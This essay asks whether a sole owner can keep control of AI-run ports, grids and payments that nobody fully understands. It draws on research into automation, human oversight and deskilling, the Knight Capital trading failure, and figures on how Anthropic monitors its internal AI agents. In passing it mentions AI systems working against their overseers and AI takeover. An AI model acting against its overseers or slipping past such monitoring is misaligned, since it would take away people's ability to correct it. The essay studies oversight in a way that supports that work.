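# Can a Single Owner Control AI-Run Systems That Nobody Understands?

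## What would it mean to own a system and not control it?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that people can no longer get AI systems, or the institutions that depend on them, to do what those people want. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) follows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in dividing it into two kinds: active, in which an AI system works against the people in charge, and passive, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight for various reasons. Many accounts attribute the passive kind to competition, because firms and states hand decisions to machines when their rivals do. A single owner with undisputed authority would not face that pressure. Whether that owner would still lose control, simply because the system had become too complex and too fast to follow, is a separate question, and much of the relevant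 research predates modern AI.

Suppose one person or one unified body owns the ports, the power grid and the payment system of a small country. The law and the guards are under the owner's authority, which no rival firm, neighbouring state or ambitious deputy can contest. AI systems make and carry out nearly all the decisions. They assign berths to ships, match supply to demand on the grid, and approve or refuse payments. The owner can veto anything, and every morning the same systems provide a summary a couple of pages long.

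The case is imaginary, but the delegation in it is plausible. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, announced a framework to move half of the UAE government's sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks over many steps by itself. The stated purpose, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, is "autonomous execution and decision-making". The plan is not evidence that such delegation works. The UAE also has many rivals, while the owner in the example has none.

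The thought experiment leaves out rivals because of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the main cause is competition, because those who keep people in charge eventually lose out to those who do not. If an owner without rivals still ends up unable to steer the ports and the grid, something else must be responsible, and the most likely cause is that nobody can follow what the system does any more. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) lists this as a separate route in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He writes that the spread of AI might make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and to shape what happens, but he sets the possibility aside because his subject is AI systems that seize power.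 An owner without rivals might still replace people with AI to save money or for convenience, so the experiment does not rule out every other cause, but it does rule out competition.

### What there is to understand

For an owner, understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do, explain why it did what it did, and say what a given intervention would change. Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. An owner who has watched a port clear its queue by Friday for years may reliably predict that it will do so again, yet have no idea how. After a blackout, engineers may correctly explain what happened and still fail to foresee the next one. Someone may be able to both predict and explain what the grid does and still not know what would happen if the owner overruled it, because nobody ever has. This last gap is the most serious for an owner whose main means of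 control is a veto.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to explain when human supervision of AI works. An overseer, they argue, must sufficiently understand what the system is doing, what state it is in, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would do. The overseer does not need to understand the rest, provided they know enough to achieve the objective.

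A person can also fail to understand such a system in three ways. They may not know how the model's billions of numbers turn an input into an output. They may not know the reasons for a single decision, such as why the port held a freighter offshore on Tuesday. And they may understand any one decision without understanding how thousands of them fit together.

Suppose the port delays a freighter carrying spare transformers because a storm has backed up the berths and food shipments take priority. Without the spares, the system that runs the grid raises the evening price of power to reduce the load on its old transformers. A cold-storage firm cannot pay the higher bill, so the payment system marks it as a credit risk, and the next shipment of food goes to another country. The owner could get a good explanation for every decision in this invented sequence and still not see how one led to the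 next. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same point about society at large, which they say can drift away from what people want while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies this difference to the design of supervision. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight means monitoring behaviour over many cases, for instance to catch a model whose performance drifts, and leads to redesign or retraining. An owner could employ ten thousand people to check individual berths and payments and still have no systemic oversight. Seeing the models' internals would not fill the gap either. Harbour masters ran ports for centuries without knowing what went on inside a docker's brain, but they knew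 the harbour, and the owner risks losing that knowledge.

### Oversight that works and oversight in name

Effective oversight is supervision that would notice a serious departure from the owner's aims and correct it in time. Nominal oversight has the procedures of supervision, such as approvals, reports and a right of veto, but would not change the outcome when it mattered. Both definitions depend on what would happen if something went wrong, so a year without vetoes does not show which kind of oversight an owner has. The owner may have had no reason to intervene, or may have been unable to see the problem.

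Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer:

- **Causal power**: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access**: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation.
- **Self-control**: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions**: the overseer wants to do what the role is for.

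They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and use "effective" to mean effective enough for the context. They measure it by how much it reduces risk, though they allow that others could choose a different objective. For a sole owner, the natural measure is the owner's own aims. By that measure, a tyrant's oversight of a cruel system can be perfectly effective.

We can grant that the owner meets two conditions on the list, self-control and fitting intentions. This is a sober adult who reads the summary each morning and wants the ports to serve the purposes for which the owner keeps them. The owner also fully meets a third condition, causal power. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a post whose holder everyone ignores by default. They count an unattractive option as real, and their example is someone who halts an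 entire production line for fun. The owner's veto is therefore a real option, even though using it would freeze the country's payments for a day.

The trouble starts with what the owner can know. Suppose the summary correctly shows refused payments at a steady 0.4%. To use the veto well, the owner would have to know that this line, one of forty, includes the refusal involving the cold-storage firm, and how striking down the rule that caught the firm would affect all the other payments. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (x-risk is short for existential risk) reproduces an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old with no real adult allies inherits a trillion-dollar company. Cotra meant the child to stand for people trying to train AI systems much smarter than they are. The analogy also fits the owner here, because the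 child legally owns the company but has no way to tell a good manager from a bad one.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate and a veto a switch. A gate holds an action until a person approves it, while a switch lets a process run until a person stops it. With only a veto, anything the owner doesn't understand and so doesn't stop will go ahead. Because the summary arrives the next morning, the veto mostly affects later decisions. Baum and Laux point out that a person who reviews daily logs can change how the system behaves from then on, but not the decision it has already made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" to describe someone who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, which is roughly the owner's position. This arrangement scales well, but the overseer learns of individual harm late.

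Adding a gate, where a person must approve the system's outputs, doesn't help if that person doesn't understand the system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) draws on 2024 reporting about AI-assisted targeting in war, where officers held such a gate but spent as little as twenty seconds before approving an output, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. They neither examined nor understood how the system classified people. Organisations can also benefit from keeping the human's role vague. *Humanwashing* (2026) observes that when a regulation exempts systems in which a human plays a role, organisations have an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without being more specific.

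Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The owner has a rarer problem, which is having plenty of power to act but little idea where to use it.

Even an honest summary does not solve this problem, because the owner's only picture of the grid comes from the grid's own machines. Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system being overseen. They ask whether the overseer could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. Their example is a clinician who has supervised an intensive-care warning system for so long that they have absorbed its way of perceiving risk. The clinician can still override an alert, but the system helped form the sense of danger they use to decide.

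### What the owner could lose

Oversight is different from control, though Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that writers on AI often confuse the two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful definition of control, which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. The paper adds that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. The owner could lose all control over berth schedules without being worse off, so long as trade still flowed where they wanted it. Saying that the owner has lost control should therefore mean that they have lost it over outcomes they care about.

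Bales distinguishes "power over" someone, the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do, from "power to", the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Bales is writing about power over people, but the idea fits an owner's command of machines well enough. The owner in the example keeps complete power over the AI systems, however little the owner understands, but might lose "power to". Say the owner wants the fishing towns in the north to prosper and orders cheap winter electricity for them. The price falls, demand jumps, the grid system rations supply in the evenings, and the fish spoils. The owner forbids rationing in the north, and another problem appears elsewhere. The owner gets further from making the towns prosper even though the systems obey every order.

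An owner can lack control of a system even if nobody has taken control from them. Domination, Bales's word for illegitimate power over others, always has a loser, because one party is subject to the other. But one party can lose "power to", the ability to do things, without another party gaining it. Chin and colleagues similarly conclude that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI gaining control.

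Bales also describes disenfranchisement, in which AI systems rather than humans play the key role in determining how society develops. Even a world that followed the dictatorial whims of a single human would not qualify, because a human would still be deciding. Under a sole owner, everyone else in the country may have lost their say long ago, so whether the country counts as disenfranchised depends on whether the owner still decides anything.

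Whether an owner understands or controls a system is a separate question from whether anyone is harmed. *What Success Might Look Like*, a hopeful piece of fiction, describes Alice, the chief executive of a company that maintains a superintelligence. She cannot understand the details of what her company is doing. A copy of the same AI looks after her and implements her plans, while the superintelligences around it create value for humans. Her ignorance does no harm in the story, and she may not have lost control either, if the plans are really hers. An owner who understands the grid perfectly, on the other hand, can deliberately black out a disloyal city. Some losses of control might also be welcome. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control.

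### The claim under test

The intuition that owners might be left behind is more than a decade old. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, wrote in 2014 that humans would find it increasingly difficult to control directly what happens in a world where machines do nearly all productive work, management and investment included. For an owner without rivals, the claim comes to a chain of four steps:

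1. The system outgrows human understanding. No person can predict the whole, explain it, or say what an intervention would change.
2. The owner lets this happen, though no rival forces it.
3. Going back becomes costly. The people who could run the ports by hand have left, and a veto of anything large does damage that nobody can estimate beforehand.
4. The owner's decisions stop determining outcomes, even while the systems go on obeying them.

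Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe permanent disempowerment as a similar process in which people transfer authority to AI, their agency erodes, and they lose any realistic means of restoring it. They insist that each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone does not establish that disempowerment will be permanent, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

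That caution applies strongly to the owner, because the steps are different kinds of claim. Whether a system outgrows understanding depends on its complexity and speed. Whether an owner would permit it depends on motive. This second step seems the weakest at first, since an owner with no rivals can go slowly, keep the old staff on, and forbid any system that nobody can explain. Going back would still be possible even if it meant heavy losses, just as a veto is still a real option even if its consequences would be dreadful. The further claim that the owner's decisions would then determine nothing assumes that control requires understanding. This is far from obvious, since plenty of people drive well without being able to say what a gearbox does.

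## Why does supervision get harder as automation gets better?

Someone who supervises an automated system gets little practice at running it, whereas a driver who knows nothing about gearboxes still gets plenty of practice at driving. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer handled normal operation and a person had to step in when something went wrong. She argued that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on that person, and that automation leaves the person less fit for the job.

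### The work that is left over

Bainbridge observed that a designer may see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to get rid of them. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the person who does them. Suppose the port's systems berth four hundred ships a week without help and pass the harbour master only the hard cases, such as a leaking tanker or a disputed cargo. Those cases are now harder than they were before, because the harbour master no longer spends the rest of the week on ordinary ships.

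The operator also has to watch the system and take over if it fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched a machine for years may be no better than a beginner. They may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. They could call a more experienced supervisor, but the supervisor will be out of practice too.

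People also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves, which they need to diagnose faults. They recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand or remember much of it. She reported some concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them. Nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills.

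For the first years after the handover, the supervisors would be people who used to run the ports. An owner could easily mistake their success for proof that people can supervise AI perfectly well, when it wouldn't show whether successors who had never run a port could do the same after they retired.

Even an operator with all the old skills needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge observed that operators keep in mind what they have already decided, what the process will probably do next, and what they will have to do about it, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called from another room by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act quickly on minimal information. If shutting the process down is simple and cheap,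 the machine can do that and give people time to think. But nobody can shut down an aircraft in flight, and shutting down a country's power grid is not a much better option.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

People are bad at monitoring, even though it sounds easier than taking over. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers traditionally made operators write a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

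Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller can keep the level constant for days by letting in more water. Once the inlet valve is fully open and the leak is still growing, the level drops, but by then the leak is large. Bainbridge warned that operators may not see a trend until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements of this kind and to fail obviously. In the owner's country, the grid system could shift load away from ageing transformers for years while the morning summary correctly showed a steady supply.

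A better summary might not help. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so well designed that they could take it in without thinking. People remember what they had to work on. The owner who reads a clear two-page summary every morning may know less about the ports after ten years than a clerk who had to piece the same facts together from shipping manifests.

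### Checking a machine that decides better than you do

Training and shorter shifts might ease all of these problems, but Bainbridge's strongest argument applies even to an operator who is alert, skilled and fully up to date. Managers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

If engineers can fully specify a decision, Bainbridge wrote, a computer can make it more quickly than a person, take more factors into account and apply more precise criteria. So no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge from a higher level whether the decisions look acceptable. But if managers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, human judgement is an odd standard to check them against. Bainbridge called the operator's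 job "an impossible task".

Say the port's system leaves a berth empty for six hours while ships wait outside. The harbour master thinks this is a mistake. The system may be allowing for a change in the wind, or it may have a fault, and working out which would take the harbour master a week. If the harbour master overrules every decision that looks wrong, the port loses the benefit of the system, but there is no point in reviewing decisions without ever overruling one. Any rule in between requires somebody to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and nobody at the port knows that.

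The argument has limits. Given the week, the harbour master might well find the error, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Some results, such as whether the lights are on, are also easy to judge without following the decisions behind them. But in one way her argument is stronger now than it was in 1983. An investigator could at least compare what the computers she wrote about did with the rules engineers had written for them, but nobody writes out the rules by which a modern AI model would assign a berth.

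### Slowing the machine down

As a remedy, Bainbridge proposed that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them "using methods and criteria, and at a rate, which the operator can follow". Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to where the disagreement begins.

The port's system would have to run more slowly and also plan roughly as a good harbour master does, with reasons that a person can examine one at a time. Limiting it to one decision an hour would achieve little if it still chose berths by a criterion that no harbour master could recognise. Bainbridge accepted that a method people can follow may not be the most efficient technically. Every day, ships would wait longer, more food would spoil, and the grid would need more spare capacity, in return for supervision that might matter once in ten years.

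An owner without rivals could accept that for the ports. The grid is harder, because some faults there spread within seconds. For failures that fast, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. An owner who insisted on following every decision might therefore have to do without some systems.

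### What recent experiments found

Researchers have begun to test parts of this argument on people who work with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new, who resemble the successors in Bainbridge's account. They recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Both groups then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

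The developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points, which is nearer 15% than 17%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average. The median developer without it ran into three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin think people probably learned by solving these errors.

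Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Two others, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn.

Shen and Tamkin measured learning over about an hour, in people who did not need Trio for their jobs. They cannot say whether the AI group would have caught up over several months, or whether a good quiz score means someone would catch an AI's mistake at work. They expect the effect to be worse with AI agents, which need less from the user than a chat assistant does, but they did not test any.

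The experiment also leaves open whether experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on that comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI.

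Each of these doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop of that size within months is startling if AI caused it, but it may have other causes. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients seen before and after the tool arrived differed in other ways that could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study gives no figures for how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could greatly affect how much they find. In a comment carried by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The heavier workload may explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this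 study.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations at the start and 30.0% at the end. Only the less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool, going from 31.9% to 39.5%.

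Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without the tool again. But their trial was too small to exclude a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Neither study closely resembles the owner's situation. The doctors held the instrument throughout, and the AI only marked the screen. In the owner's ports, nobody would have days of unassisted work in which to recover their skills.

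### Whether overseeing AI harms the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and puts it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and judge whether each one is safe, all at once and with far more material than they can review. As requests for approval keep coming, people stop reading them closely and rely on short cuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People then get less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they see, so they become worse at both. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train AI models on the careless judgements of tired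 overseers.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and report no experiment of their own on overseers. Much of the research they draw on concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise an agent. The difference matters to an owner because if watching is itself harmful, hiring more overseers would harm more people. But if people lose skill because they no longer do the work, the owner can have the overseers spend half of every week doing it. Shen and Tamkin's results fit the second explanation better, since the developers who learned least were those who left the thinking to the assistant. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would help in either case: interfaces that make people pause at important points, rotation of overseers, training in the signs of fatigue, and procedures that keep professional skills in use.

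In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) call the wider problem the "Capability–Comprehension Gap": people achieve more with AI while their own understanding of the task gets worse. When a system supplies a finished answer, its users no longer work out which assumptions matter or what evidence is missing. Without the intermediate steps, nobody has to defend the choices made along the way. People also stop checking sooner, when an answer sounds right instead of when it has passed a test. This does no visible damage while the answers are good, but it becomes a problem when something unusual happens and somebody has to reconstruct what the system did and why.

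Lin and colleagues argue that more accurate AI would not remove the problem, because people learn from failures and would see fewer of them. Bainbridge had similarly argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the people who look after them. Lin and colleagues also explain why ordinary remedies may not work. Telling people to pay attention does not help someone who notices the anomaly at once but has no idea what to do about it. Practising the work by hand may be more than an overseer needs, since a developer can forget the exact syntax of a language and still know how a program is likely to fail. This is encouraging for an owner who will never learn to do the work, such as docking a ship. Lin and colleagues also expect oversight to collapse suddenly, rather than decline steadily, once understanding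 falls below some minimum, but that remains a hypothesis.

### What pilots have and the owner lacks

Aviation shows, however, that a heavily automated system with human supervisors can be very safe. Airlines automated much of the flying over several decades, and flying became far safer. Pilots need a licence and regularly practise in simulators for emergencies that most of them will never face in the air. Engines, weather forecasting and accident investigation also improved over the same period, so automation does not account for all of the improvement in safety.

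Evidence from colonoscopy supports the same reply. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A patient could sensibly prefer a doctor who has lost a little skill but uses the tool to a more skilled doctor without it, because the lost skill matters only when the tool is off or wrong.

Bainbridge anticipated some of this and proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that suggestion seemed laughable. She also cited a study in which pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. But she wrote that "unknown faults cannot be simulated", so simulator practice can teach operators only general strategies for handling them. There is also no proven programme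 of practice for people who work with AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The owner is also in a much worse position than a pilot. Pilots learn to fly before they supervise an autopilot, so simulator training can preserve a skill they already have. The owner never ran a port or a power grid, and has no such skill to preserve. Flight simulators work because engineers understand aircraft well enough to imitate them, and because thousands of similar aircraft have flown, and a few have crashed, in ways that trainers can study. There is only one such country, its systems keep changing, and perhaps only the AI systems that run it could build a faithful simulator of it.

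But the owner of an airline usually can't fly either, and employs pilots. The owner of the ports could likewise keep a staff of licensed harbour masters and grid engineers and have them run everything by hand one day a month. The staff might like this. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. With no rivals, the owner would have to accept only the cost and the delays.

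Manual days would preserve the staff's skill at running a port by hand. If the AI systems use much the same methods, only faster, the harbour masters will also be good judges of what those systems do. If the systems use methods that no harbour master ever used, the staff will be practising on a simpler port with fewer ships. They could keep food coming in after a shutdown, which matters a great deal, but they still could not say why the full system held the freighter offshore on Tuesday, or what would have happened if the owner had ordered it in.

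## What happens when machines act faster than people can read?

A harbour master with a week to investigate might find out why the port's system held the freighter offshore on Tuesday, but that would be too late to help get its spare transformers ashore on time. By then the port would have berthed several hundred more ships, and the grid and the payment system would have made millions more decisions.

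*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people may take longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener was answering people who thought that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, and that its makers could therefore always step in. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But a machine that is faster than its owner can act before the owner understands what it is doing, even if it is no more intelligent. Wiener saw this problem in the checkers programs of the time, which could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

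Wiener compared being in charge of a machine that acts faster than people can read to having ataxia, in which the muscles work but the person can't sense where their limbs are. Someone with ataxia falls over just as surely as someone who is paralysed. Similarly, an owner with a working off switch may not know when to use it until it is too late.

In his other example, the machines work at an ordinary pace. The owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because the factory has filled the warehouses with bottles nobody will buy, and the owner learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. An owner therefore has to compare the time it takes to notice a problem, work out what it is and act with the time it takes for the damage to become irreversible.

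An overseer can fall behind for different reasons. An act may be over before anyone can respond, even if anybody who saw it would know it was wrong. There may be too many items to look at, even if people could understand any one of them. Or a single item may be beyond human understanding, however long someone studies it. The right remedy depends on which of these problems an owner faces. Hiring more staff helps people get through more items but does not help with a fault that is over in a second. A compulsory delay gives people time to react but does not make a decision easier to follow.

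### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its own software lost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, gives the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

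Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

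In the last days of July, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, those seven handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders, roughly 1,500 a second.

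The staff had some warning. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed a very large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

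When Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, and later paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's case (SEC, 2013).

Knight had full authority over the router and could easily have switched off its eight servers within 45 minutes. But the staff did not know what was wrong, and switching them off would have stopped good orders as well as bad ones. When the staff used their authority, they made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

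Senior managers had not understood the firm's controls either. That March, the chief executive had signed an annual certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule. It was supposed to confirm that the controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice the mistake, and neither did the eight senior employees who had signed a report with a similar one.

No person could have stopped the individual trades at 1,500 a second, but human reaction time does not explain why the warnings went unread for an hour and a half. The fault was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and a second technician could have found it by looking at the eighth server. Even without finding it, Knight could have installed an automatic shutdown for the router, triggered when it sent out more orders than customers had placed. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other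 trading.

An owner can therefore largely make up for slow human reactions by deciding beforehand when a system must stop. A brake on the router would have worked even if nobody at Knight remembered what Power Peg was. But somebody has to choose what the brake measures and where to set the limit. That is easy for a router, which should never buy more shares than customers ordered. It is harder for a power grid, where a sudden rise in demand may be a fault or just a cold evening, and a brake that trips too easily could black out the country. Knight's losses prove that complete authority is not enough, but not that people cannot manage fast trading, since Knight's controls were also poor.

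### How much there is to read

A brake is for emergencies, but the rest of the time the owner needs to know what the systems are doing, and somebody has to read about it. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A supervisor who gave each agent one second of attention would need eight hours and twenty minutes to check them all, and by then the first agent would have been running unwatched for more than eight hours.

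The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 a second. One person spending a second on each would need nearly 32 years without sleep. About 1,650 people working full time could review them all in a month, but nobody can judge much in one second. At thirty seconds each, the review would take about 50,000 people. A government could hire that many, but each would see only about 20,000 of the billion decisions.

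At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, as The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* also reported. That comes to roughly 21,000 blocked decisions in the month. A second system checks what the agents have already done and flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. Mint adds that about 50 of the most serious cases a week go to a person, or about one in every 2,000 flagged records. Fifty may be enough if the machines choose them well, but nobody can tell whether they do by looking only at those fifty.

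People at Anthropic still assign the work. Ghaffary, using the same figures, reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the person does not have to understand the result to do this.

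Computer code allows a more realistic estimate, because people are supposed to read it. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 changed lines an hour. In early 2024, the median regular contributor to the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied submitted about 6,300 lines a quarter, which would take a colleague 31 hours to read. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was about 17,700 lines, or 89 hours of reading. That would take up about a sixth of the colleague's working time, which is inconvenient but still manageable.

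According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Reviewers have to read the code whatever its quality. If an engineer had started at 6,300 lines a quarter and then produced eight times as many, a colleague would need 250 hours to read them, nearly half the working hours in a quarter. At about seventeen times the starting figure, reading that engineer's code would be a full-time job.

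### Whether reviewers are keeping up

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that human review is declining. They examined 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub, where developers propose changes to shared code and others can review and comment on them. They compared the first three months of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted rose by 183%. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with visible traces of AI, and to 46% for other changes.

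Reviewers were still commenting, though. The study's monthly figures work out to about 1.45 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without traces of AI. Over the same period, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, or 770 where there were traces of AI. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore came from changes getting longer. We would expect this if the amount of code limited how thoroughly reviewers could check it.

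Someone other than the author reviewed just under 80% of changes without traces of AI, both in early 2024 and in June 2026. Changes with traces of AI were reviewed less often, by about eight percentage points, but this gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of changes. The gap may therefore come from a few very busy projects.

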